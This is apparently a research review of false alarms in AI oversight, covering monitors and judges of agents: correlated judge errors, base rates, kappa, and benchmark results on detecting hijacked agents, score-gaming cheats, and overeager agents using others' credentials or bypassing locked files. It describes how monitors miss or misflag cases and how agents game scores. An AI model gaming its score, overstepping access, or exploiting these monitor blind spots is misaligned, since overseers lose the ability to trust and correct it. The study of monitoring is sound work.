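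Copies of one model are the extreme case. In *When the Judge Changes*, a small model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

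Kohli summarises the overlap among *k* judges as an effective number of votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a vote. When they added five smaller models to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the enlarged panel was slightly less accurate than the three best frontier models alone.

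Some of what Kohli counts as shared error may be benign disagreement. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each item, and deliberately included many items on which people were divided. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their errors were cases of seeing a contradiction where most people saw none. The models may share a stricter notion of contradiction. A panel of AI monitors could likewise share a strict reading of a rule, and then a unanimous flag would show only that they read the rule alike.

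The problem of correlated errors is older than language models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written to one missile-defence specification. By Bishop's account, they firmly rejected independence because programmers tended to make similar mistakes. In a later NASA experiment, using an average group of three programs instead of a single program reduced the failure rate only by a factor of four.

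### Alarms on the difference itself

If two honest reviewers each misjudge 5% of benign cases independently, exactly one of them errs, and so they disagree, on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of benign cases. If each also detects 90% of misbehaviour, again independently, they disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of bad cases. Among 100,000 cases with a 0.1% base rate of misbehaviour, an alarm that flags every disagreement would flag about 9,490 benign cases and 18 bad ones, so more than 99.8% of its flags would be false alarms.

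Misbehaviour is rare, and disagreement between reviewers is also very weak evidence of it. In the odds form of Bayes's rule, a disagreement multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by only 18/9.5, or 1.9. If each reviewer detected 95% of misbehaviour, this factor would be exactly 1, and a disagreement would provide no evidence either way. If they detected 99%, a disagreement would make misbehaviour less likely, because two such reviewers would rarely disagree about a real case. A flag from both reviewers multiplies the odds by 0.81/0.0025, or 324. Shared errors would reduce that factor, but an alarm triggered only by disagreement ignores cases that both reviewers flag.

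Comparison alarms make more sense when one output comes from a trusted source. If a system compares an agent's work with a trusted model's, and misbehaviour always produces a difference, the alarm catches all 100 bad cases. With the same 9.5% rate of benign differences, it still raises about 9,490 false alarms, so about 1% of its flags are correct.

The trusted model may also be weaker than the agent it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grades were too low for models more accurate than the grader, because a correct answer got no credit when the grader's own answer was wrong. An agent that becomes more accurate than its checker will therefore set off more alarms when it is right.

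### Correct programs that disagree

Two outputs can differ even when neither contains a mistake. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that this can happen in programs whose task appears to have a single right answer. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so two correct programs that do the same calculation in a different order may get slightly different results. The difference is harmless unless the programs compare their results with a cut-off.

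Suppose a specification for a pump accepts any pressure reading within 0.1 of the true value. If the reading is 100 or less, the program keeps the pump running. If it is higher, the program doubles it, then slows the pump if the result is below 200.05 and stops the pump if it is above. Three correct programs calculate the same pressure.

| Program | Pressure | Above 100? | Doubled | Above 200.05? | Output |
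|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.98 | No | – | – | Run |
| B | 100.02 | Yes | 200.04 | No | Slow |
| C | 100.03 | Yes | 200.06 | Yes | Stop |

All three readings are acceptable, but the outputs have nothing in common and there is no majority. A comparison alarm would go off even though no program has a fault.

Allowing a margin does not solve the problem. If the programs treat anything up to 100.05 as not above 100, the cut-off has only moved, and readings of 100.04 and 100.06 fall on either side of it. Rounding to one decimal place fails in the same way, because 100.04 becomes 100.0 and 100.06 becomes 100.1. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, gives a theorem by Brilliant and colleagues that no method works if each program applies it separately, except turning every number into the same constant, which is useless. The reason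 is that if neighbouring numbers always had to give the same result, 1 would have to match 2, 2 would have to match 3, and so on until every number matched every other.

Such coincidences are rare for any one comparison but add up over many. Suppose the values are spread evenly over a range of 10 units and the two programs' values typically differ by 0.01. A cut-off falls between them about once in 1,000 comparisons. If each run makes 50 such comparisons on unrelated quantities, about 5% of runs contain a disagreement. These numbers are illustrative, and according to the textbook, there is no general way to estimate the real frequency.

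Brilliant and colleagues propose that each program attach a warning to any result that depended on a close comparison with a cut-off, so that the voter can ignore that result. This leaves the voter with fewer results, possibly none. How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. A program that uses only current readings will agree with the others again once the readings move away from the cut-off. If one program has marked a sensor as broken and ignores it from then on, the programs may never agree again.

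Monitors that score suspicion have the same problem at their thresholds. If the threshold is 0.70, two reviewers who give scores of 0.69 and 0.71 nearly agree but reach opposite verdicts. A system that compared their scores and allowed for small differences would raise no alarm. Bishop describes a similar arrangement on Airbus aircraft, where one computer watches another and the pair shuts down only if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Such a margin works for quantities that vary smoothly, but not for a choice between incompatible actions. When two trains approach a junction, a signalling program can safely stop either one and let the other pass. Two programs may make different safe choices, and a margin can't reconcile them because the choices don't differ by a measurable amount.

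### Disagreement as proof that someone is wrong

Disagreement can also be evidence about the reviewers. In a rerun of the three-country reactor project, comparing the programs' outputs exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. The conditions were favourable because the programs were early versions with many faults and the investigators analysed every discrepancy. One of the two missed faults may not have been a fault, under a reading of the specification that Bishop considers quite reasonable.

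A stricter form of this idea needs no answer key. If two reviewers give different verdicts on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one reviewer has made ten or more mistakes. If they agree on all 100, their verdicts don't show how accurate they are, since both could be entirely right or entirely wrong. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm. The alarm uses only the number of times each reviewer gave each verdict, and checks whether any possible set of correct answers would let every reviewer meet a required accuracy. If none would, at least one reviewer falls short.

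Suppose one reviewer flags 80 of 100 cases and another flags 20, and each must be right on more than half of the bad cases and more than half of the benign ones. The first reviewer passes only if more than 60 cases are bad, since otherwise the 80 flags would include at least half of the benign cases. The second passes only if fewer than 40 are bad, since 20 flags can't cover more than half of 40 or more bad cases. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one reviewer fails no matter which cases are bad.

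When two reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts, the alarm goes off if the shares of actions they flag differ by more than 100% minus the required accuracy, apart from small effects of whole-number counts. The strict and lenient reviewers at the start of this section flag 4.5% and 1.1% of actions, a difference of 3.4 percentage points, so they would set off the alarm at any required accuracy above about 96.6%. At least one of them would in fact fall short of the standard, but the alarm would not show which reviewer had read the rule as intended.

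Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, applied the method to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers. The human graders preferred the first answer 5 times, preferred the second 10 times and declared 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. It follows from these counts alone that the two graders cannot both have been more than 46% accurate on every kind of verdict. Judged against other human experts, GPT-4 was about 14% accurate on ties, so the 46% limit was correct but loose.

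The proof applies to the reviewers as a group. It doesn't identify a particular case, reviewer, or cause, and it assumes that each case has a correct answer. The absence of an alarm proves nothing either, and Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm cannot detect reviewers who all fail in the same way. This is a serious gap for AI monitors because language models' errors overlap strongly. Statistical models can estimate each reviewer's error rate from patterns of disagreement, but only by adding assumptions about how the errors are related.

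### Cohen's kappa when misbehaviour is rare

Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa. The percentage is hard to interpret alone, because two reviewers who each pass 80% of cases at random will agree 68% of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If *Pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *Pₑ* is the share expected from two reviewers who give verdicts at random, each at their own usual rate, then

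*κ* = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewers. The table assumes two reviewers who each detect 90% of misbehaviour and flag 2% of benign cases, and whose errors are independent. The third column gives the chance that one reviewer flags a case, given that the other did.

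| Base rate | Raw agreement | Agreement on flags | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 88% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 95% | 75% | 0.72 |
| 1% | 96% | 30% | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 6% | 0.04 |

The reviewers' competence is the same in every row. As misbehaviour becomes rarer, they agree more often because nearly all cases are benign and both reviewers pass most of those. The agreement expected by chance also rises, until the observed agreement is barely higher.

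Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with two pairs of raters, each agreeing on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 for the pair whose verdicts split about evenly between yes and no, and 0.32 for the pair who mostly say yes. Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can be higher for raters who differ more in strictness. Two raters who say yes to 60 and 70 of 100 cases, and agree on 60 of the 100, have a kappa of 0.13. If they say yes to 60 and 30 cases and still agree on 60, kappa rises to 0.26, because they would agree less often by chance.

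The paradox affects tests of AI judges. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 on tampering with the computing environment and −0.02 on exhausting its resources. The paper attributes such low scores largely to the rarity of these violations. Rarity explains how kappa can be so low despite high raw agreement, but it doesn't show that the judge is reliable. A kappa of zero or below means that the judge and the annotators flagged the same actions no more often than expected by chance, so their high raw agreement came from the benign actions. With so few violations, the judge may be poor or the sample may be too small to tell.

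Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. At a base rate of 1%, the two reviewers in the table agree on 98% of passes but only 30% of flags. Shankar and Bangdiwala instead recommend a single measure, the B-statistic, which stays closer to raw agreement when one verdict dominates. In one of their examples, two raters both say yes to 90 cases and disagree on the other 10, which gives a B-statistic of 0.895. If the rare no were the flag, the B-statistic would be this high even though neither rater ever confirmed the other's flags.

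## Tests of AI monitors on cases with known answers

When experimenters plant misbehaviour in some cases and keep comparable cases clean, they can count a monitor's false alarms directly. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the evidence the monitor sees or the wording of its instructions. In several of these tests, the false-alarm rate changed much more than the detection rate.

### Rare attacks and hard negatives

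An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, audits eleven evaluations of systems that look for hijacked or abnormal agents. The share of test cases that were attacks or anomalies ranged from 16% to 86% across the evaluations, and no evaluation varied its own share.

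The paper's own experiment used 831 attacked runs and 825 unattacked ones. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 is a simple statistical model based on which tools the agent used and features such as the length of the run. At its threshold, it caught 77% of the attacks and flagged 19% of the unattacked runs. About 80% of its flags were correct because half the test runs were attacks. At a 2% base rate, 7.6% would be correct.

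The 7.6% precision depends a lot on which benign runs the test includes. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs but 39% of hard negatives, which made up 27% of all benign runs. At a 2% base rate, precision would be 11.7% if the benign runs were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Moving the base rate from 1% to 3% would change precision by about as much, so reports of precision should include both the base rate and the share of hard negatives.

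Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta has released, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two collections of agent runs. The monitor gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and the model checks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. On AgentDojo it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of clean ones, which gives a precision of 32% at a 2% base rate. On AgentDrift it flagged 87% of attacked runs and 31% of the others, which gives a precision of 5.4% at the same base rate. The detection rate hardly changed, but the false-alarm rate was about eight times as high. One likely reason is that AgentDrift includes hard negatives, while the clean AgentDojo runs are just runs without an attack.

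Some of the AgentDojo false alarms occurred because Claude refused to answer, not because it found anything suspicious. AlignmentCheck treats an unreadable answer as a flag. Without the refusals, the false-alarm rate falls from 3.8% to 2.8%.

Flags on attacks that the agent ignored are harder to classify. They are false alarms if the monitor's job is to find misbehaving agents, though a security team might still want to know about the attempts. With Claude, AlignmentCheck flagged 6% of 4,987 failed attacks. With the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 21%.

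*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict misconduct before it happens. It pairs ethical sequences of actions with sequences that serve a hidden unethical aim, and shows the monitor only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, a university revises its admissions criteria to favour applicants tied to particular staff, although each step looks legitimate. At a base rate of 8%, only 35% of the flags from Google's Gemma 3 27B would be correct, and it missed 14% of the unethical sequences. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical sequences. None of the models assessed met the paper's lenient standard, which was to miss at most 25% of unethical sequences and have at least 70% of flags correct.

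Even zero false alarms on benign test cases is weak evidence that a monitor's flags will be reliable when the base rate is far below 8%. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% has about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms in 1,000 benign cases. If GPT-5.4's true false-alarm rate were 0.3%, only 19% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 0.1%.

Checking references is a more ordinary task with the same problem. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for invented or garbled references in scientific papers. Of the 1,119 references in their main test set, 54% are faulty. The last column of the table gives the precision calculated for a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions.

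| Checker | Faulty references caught | Valid references flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 2.6% |

With GPT-5.1, a person would have to check 24 valid references for every faulty one. Gemini has the highest precision because it flags so few references, but it misses more than half of the faulty ones. Across the table, the detection rate varies by a factor of two and the false-alarm rate by a factor of fourteen.

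### Giving the monitor more to read

More information can make a monitor flag more work without making it much better at telling good work from bad. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In each task, a user listed several requirements, and an assistant recommended either a restaurant that met them all or one that failed exactly one requirement. The reviewing model saw a set of customer reviews, which always included the one that exposed the error.

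The experimenters varied only the assistant's account of its own work and the labels on the customer reviews. The account ranged from nothing to a step-by-step description in which the assistant claimed to have verified the requirements. The models rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when there was no account and the reviews were unlabelled, and 60% when the account was detailed. Over the same range, misses fell from 1.4% to zero.

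In signal detection terms, the detailed account shifted the models' threshold but left their ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of the recommendations are wrong, the account is worth including only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% were wrong, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

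Some of the false alarms came from the way the experimenters presented the evidence. The unlabelled reviews did not name the restaurant they described, and in about 60% of the false alarms the model's stated reason was that it could not match a review to a restaurant. When the experimenters added the name, the models stopped giving this reason. With the most elaborate account, the change also cut the false-alarm rate from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B and from 75% to 54% for MiniMax-M2.5.

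Qwen's false-alarm rate still rose with longer accounts after the reviews were labelled, from 25% with no account to 65% with the most elaborate one. In roughly half of the remaining false alarms, the model had rejected a correct recommendation because no review confirmed some requirement. Two Claude models were much steadier, and the length of the account made no clear difference to them when the reviews were labelled. The test covered only five models, too few to explain this contrast, especially since the two steadier ones come from the same company.

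The models' stated confidence did not always help filter out the false alarms. Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected one, so a filter on confidence might help with Gemma.

The reference checkers also flagged valid references when they could not confirm them. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use a lookup tool up to five times per reference, its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 43%. No bibliographic database is complete, and models with lookup tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. When a rule-based checker went first and passed only unresolved references to Claude, the combined system caught 99% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. If 2% of references were faulty,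 35% of its flags would be correct. The researchers developed the rule-based checker alongside the test and regard the result as an upper bound on performance.

### Changing the instructions

Designers who want to lower a monitor's false-alarm rate usually try rewriting its prompt first. Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on four of their 22 monitors. With the first, the monitor only had to say whether the answer contained misbehaviour. With the second, it also had to quote its evidence. With the third, it was given some labelled examples beforehand. Each cell gives the share of misbehaviour missed, then the share of benign cases flagged.

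| Monitor | Plain question | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Examples halved GPT-4o-mini's misses but raised its false-alarm rate by half, and they had a similar but milder effect on Gemini. They had the opposite effect on DeepSeek, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more. Only Qwen improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, as its false alarms fell by ten points and its misses stayed the same. Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four monitors but raised false alarms for three of them, perhaps because monitors will find a passage to quote if they are required to.

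With every prompt, each monitor's detection rate is only 1.5 to 2.4 times its false-alarm rate, so a flag roughly doubles the odds of misbehaviour. At a base rate of 1%, at most 2.4% of flags would be correct.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. The benign answers in this test respond to the same harmful requests and misleading hints as the bad ones, so most are hard negatives. Some may not be benign, because Yang and colleagues took the "benign" answers to harmful questions from an older dataset in which people had chosen the better of two replies, and the better reply can still be harmful.

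Prompt wording alone can have a large effect on a model's false-alarm rate. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested four versions of their prompt on four models and 150 references, and a single model's false-alarm rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points across the versions. The ranking of the models barely changed. A published false-alarm rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and a designer who rewrites the prompt has to measure the rate again.

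In *PreAct-Bench*, letting Qwen3-8B reason before it answered cut the share of ethical sequences it flagged from 7% to about 1%, but raised the share of unethical sequences it missed from 32% to 45%. Anthropic's second pass in Claude Code also reduced false alarms and increased misses. Reasoning gave the larger Qwen3-30B almost no benefit, since its false-alarm rate was already below 1%, and it raised the model's miss rate from 27% to 52%. When the reasoning models missed an unethical sequence, they had often judged each step separately or accepted the sequence because it looked like standard procedure.

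Extra training also changed which errors a monitor made. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on insecure computer code. It caught every insecure program in the test and flagged only 3% of the secure ones, but it missed 86% of the programs that exploited a loophole in their task. When they trained it instead on answers that follow a user's misleading hint, it missed few cases of almost every kind of misbehaviour, but it also flagged 64% to 93% of benign cases.

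### Honest failure mistaken for cheating

A monitor that looks for cheating must not flag an agent that only performed badly. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tests this with a bookkeeping task. An agent matches orders against delivery records and sees its score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without recording valid evidence. Software replays each run and checks every action against these definitions, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they also don't distinguish deliberate cheating from confusion.

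In the largest test, a small agent produced 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes. The monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 77 of the failures (48%) and 39 of the successes (35%). With a different prompt, the rates were 30% and 26%.

These results suggest that confusing failure with cheating caused only a small part of the false alarms. The monitor flagged more than a third of the runs in which nothing had gone wrong, and failure raised that rate by at most 13 percentage points. In 160 of the 162 failures, the agent had done correct work without marking it complete, so its visible score was lower than its real progress and the monitor had no inflated score to suspect.

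Kezendirane compared this monitor with a more capable one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on a separate set of runs that included 14 attempts to cheat. One prompt defined cheating as only the two known cheats, and the other defined it as any action that raises the score without real progress. The table also includes results for a simple program that checks for the two known cheats.

| Monitor and prompt | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged |
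|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two known cheats | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama, defined by effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini, two known cheats | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini, defined by effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Two-rule program | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |

Changing the prompt moved Llama from many false alarms to many misses. Gemini kept its false alarms low with either prompt, and with the effect-based prompt it caught more than twice as many cheating attempts as Llama. The better model thus combined few false alarms with fewer misses, which rewriting Llama's prompt had not achieved, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why.

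One false alarm in 35 is a rate of 2.9%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval extends to 15%. If 1% of runs involved cheating and the rest were honest failures, about 19% of Gemini's flags would be correct at the measured rates, but only 4% would be correct if the false alarm rate were 15%.

Extra evidence hurt the weaker monitor, Llama, here as well. The monitors in the table saw a computed list of what each action had changed, including which orders the agent had removed and what evidence it had recorded before marking an order complete. This list comes close to giving the answer. With the prompt that names the two cheats but without the list, Llama caught 10 of the 14 attempts and flagged 10 of the 35 honest failures. With the list, it caught three more attempts but flagged twice as many honest failures. Gemini's false alarms did not increase.

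### Reporting an error mistaken for making one

An AI judge can also penalise an agent for pointing out someone else's mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how this happened in a study where teams of three AI agents planned a trip and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent received everything its teammates wrote.

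A language model then compared the agents' outputs with six facts about the trip and counted every statement incompatible with one of them. The agents contradicted 28.9% of the facts on average when they exchanged no messages, and 55.4% when they shared everything. Rodrigues interpreted the increase as contamination, meaning that one agent's error had spread to its teammates.

But an agent can mention a wrong city without believing it is correct. If the planner writes that the booking agent chose Lisbon although the customer asked for Barcelona, the planner has caught the error. The judge had been told to count any incompatible statement, so it recorded correct reports like this as contradictions. The agents had also been explicitly told to point out discrepancies. Sharing all messages gave them more to point out, and each correct report could raise their error score.

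To measure the effect, Rodrigues had three models from different companies reread 1,832 saved outputs. For every fact, each model decided whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to someone else, gave the right value or did not mention the fact. The rate of mentions is the rate of assertions plus the rate of attributions, so the effect of sharing messages divides in the same way. In percentage points,

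20.0 (mentions) = −2.1 (assertions) + 22.0 (attributions)

with a small difference due to rounding. Reports of other agents' errors therefore accounted for the whole increase. The change in assertions was indistinguishable from zero. In the trials with shared messages, the planner and the third agent, an adviser on weather and dining, produced 50 outputs. By majority verdict, 49 of these attributed the wrong city to another source, one gave the right city and none adopted the wrong one.

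Three other judges reproduced most of the increase when Rodrigues scored their labels for mentions, so the fault was in the question rather than in the original judge being a weak model. A monitor given the same instruction would flag agents more often for reporting a problem than for keeping quiet about it.

Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim, which first appeared in a preprint based on earlier runs. Nobody can rescore those runs because only the judge's summaries were saved, not the agents' outputs. No person has checked the new labels yet, and the condition with shared messages had only ten trials. In a later set of trials, the change in assertions was −5.1 points when two judges both had to find an assertion for it to count and +1.6 points when either judge was enough, so some errors may have spread.

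### From planted cases to ordinary work

A detector can do well on planted cases by picking up traces of how the experimenters made them. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in AgentDrift's runs. On new AgentDrift runs it reached an AUROC of 0.999 with no false alarms, but on AgentDojo it did no better than chance. The language model that wrote the AgentDrift runs used a different template for each kind of case. For example, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training runs and 5% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo has a similar flaw, since nearly every hijacked run contains at least one of five fixed attack phrases and no clean run contains any of them.

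AlignmentCheck, which wasn't trained on either collection, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93. It receives the agent's actions but not the text containing the attacker's hidden instructions, so it can't rely on phrases in that text. A monitor that ranks cases well on a new task may still need a new threshold for it.

Experimenters also choose the benign cases, and their choice largely determines the false-alarm rate. Hard negatives, which are harmless actions that look bad, made up 27% of the unattacked AgentDrift runs and most of the benign cases in Yang and colleagues' test. Neither share estimates how often agents take such actions in real use. The base rates also come from other settings. The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* is roughly the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and the paper acknowledges that it is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave.

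A monitor's false alarm rate can change after a test ends because real traffic changes. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of the valid references in the main citation test, where most valid references were to papers from 2021 to 2023. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that it flagged 76% of valid references to papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as invented. A monitor of coding agents could have the same trouble with software released after its training. The monitor itself can also change while keeping the same name. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the valid references in May 2026 and 15% in September, which the team attributes to changes in the hosted service.

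The known answers are sometimes wrong or open to dispute. During an audit of the citation test, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger reclassified 27 papers in the main test set as real. They also found no agreement among conferences on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a hallucination. The rule-based checker ranks above its combination with a language model if flagging such a citation counts as a false accusation, and below it if the flag counts as correct.

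Experimenters can plant only misbehaviour they have thought of. Kezendirane tried to address this limit by testing a cheat that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent adds easy extra orders to its list and completes them to raise its score. Gemini flagged none of the 25 scripted runs, even with the prompt that defined cheating by its effect. It usually described the extra work correctly but did not treat it as cheating.

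Llama flagged all 25, and when it saw only the log of actions, it flagged none of 25 honest runs in which the agent had left as many orders unfinished. But all its explanations were false. With the log alone, it said each time that the agent had removed required orders, when the agent had added extra ones. A person who checked the explanation would find that the event it described never happened, and might well dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm.

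## Studies of human reviewers

People remain part of most automated oversight. They label the cases researchers use to test monitors, and they approve or refuse agent actions that the system sends them for review. But qualified people often disagree about the same case, and how readily they flag something depends partly on how common misbehaviour has been among the cases they have already seen.

### Why qualified people disagree

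In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe report that three specialists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center judged whether each of 748 photographs of white blood cells showed a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. All three gave the same answer for 547 of the photographs, or 73%. The specialists were applying a medical definition to a cell they could see, whereas rules about what an AI system may say or do are usually vaguer.

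*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among people who label AI output as safe or unsafe. A labeller may misunderstand the task or carry it out wrongly, the policy may be unclear, or the labellers may hold different values. To find examples, the researchers used 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. The same 123 people had rated every conversation, and safety experts had supplied a reference label for each.

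Oesterling and colleagues fitted a few simple rules to each rater's labels instead of asking the raters for their reasons. Under one rule, for example, a reply is unsafe if a false claim appears and the chatbot changes the subject. The researchers then looked for raters' rules missing from a similar set fitted to the experts' labels.

Some raters misread the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but they marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Other raters understood the task but objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the policy, which didn't make clear how to label them.

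In their example of differing values, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replies warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Differences in values are hard to separate from unclear wording. In the flat-Earth conversation, the chatbot also changed the subject, which Oesterling and colleagues elsewhere treat as a gap in the policy. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, because making a vague rule precise often means choosing between people's values. The fitted rules are also approximate. When the team tested the method on labels from five language models, the resulting rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels. Misreading the task is the easiest cause of disagreement to fix, because clearer instructions can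 remove it without anyone changing their mind about what is safe.

In a smaller check, Lim and Neo (2026) had a simulated user continue real coding sessions with a new agent, to test whether the agent would overstep its instructions (*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*). In one scenario, the user only asked questions, and a language model acting as judge flagged the agent if it changed any files. A human annotator reviewed ten of these sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with the judge on three, and one unstated standard explained all three disagreements.

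In all three disputed cases, the agent had edited only comments, documentation or notes, which the annotator did not count as real changes. The written rule covered editing, creating or deleting any file, so Lim and Neo sided with the judge, and none of the three flags was a false alarm under that rule. If the annotator's standard were used instead, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct, after weighting the ten sessions to represent all 300 in that scenario.

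The choice also changes how overeager the agents appear. The judge flagged 52 of the 300 sessions, or 17%. If only 55% of those flags count, the rate falls to about 10%. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that a small difference in wording can matter more than the judge's skill.

The other two scenarios tested whether the agent used a colleague's credentials or got around the protection on a locked file. The annotator and the judge agreed on all 18 sessions that the annotator felt able to decide. In two further sessions, the annotator could not determine the right verdict from the transcript. That kind of doubt calls for better records, and rewriting the rule would not help.

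### What disagreement does to an answer key

Researchers often score a monitor against people's labels. If the labellers disagree, somebody has to decide which label to treat as correct.

The usual way to settle disagreement between reviewers is a majority vote. Oesterling and colleagues found that most of the demographic groups they studied considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. If a monitor flagged one of those conversations, the flag would count as a false alarm under the majority's labels. The researchers suggest adding the minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if it is unsafe under any group's rules. This protects groups that the vote would overrule, but it can only add flags, not remove them.

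Another solution is to drop the contested cases. Yang and colleagues, for example, kept a label for specification gaming only if two experts both gave it. The remaining cases are easy for people, so a monitor will probably raise fewer false alarms on them than on ordinary work. This approach would have removed 201 of the 748 photographs in the blood-cell collection, but Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe kept them all because they had few images.

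Mistakes in the answer key distort a monitor's score most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 cases involve misbehaviour, and the labellers recognise 9 of them but also mislabel 1% of the benign cases. The key then lists about 109 cases as misbehaviour, of which 100 are benign. A flawless monitor would flag only the 10 real cases and match 9 of the 109 in the key, for a measured detection rate of 8%, while a monitor that copied all the labellers' mistakes would get a perfect score.

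### Missing what is rare

Human labellers' error rates change with the base rate, though this report has so far treated them as fixed, as the theory of base rates does. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for a target in cluttered images. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

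The observers' problem in this task was missing targets. False alarms were rare, at 0.03%, because a target is easy to recognise once someone has noticed it. With that false alarm rate and a 30% miss rate, about 96% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 1%.

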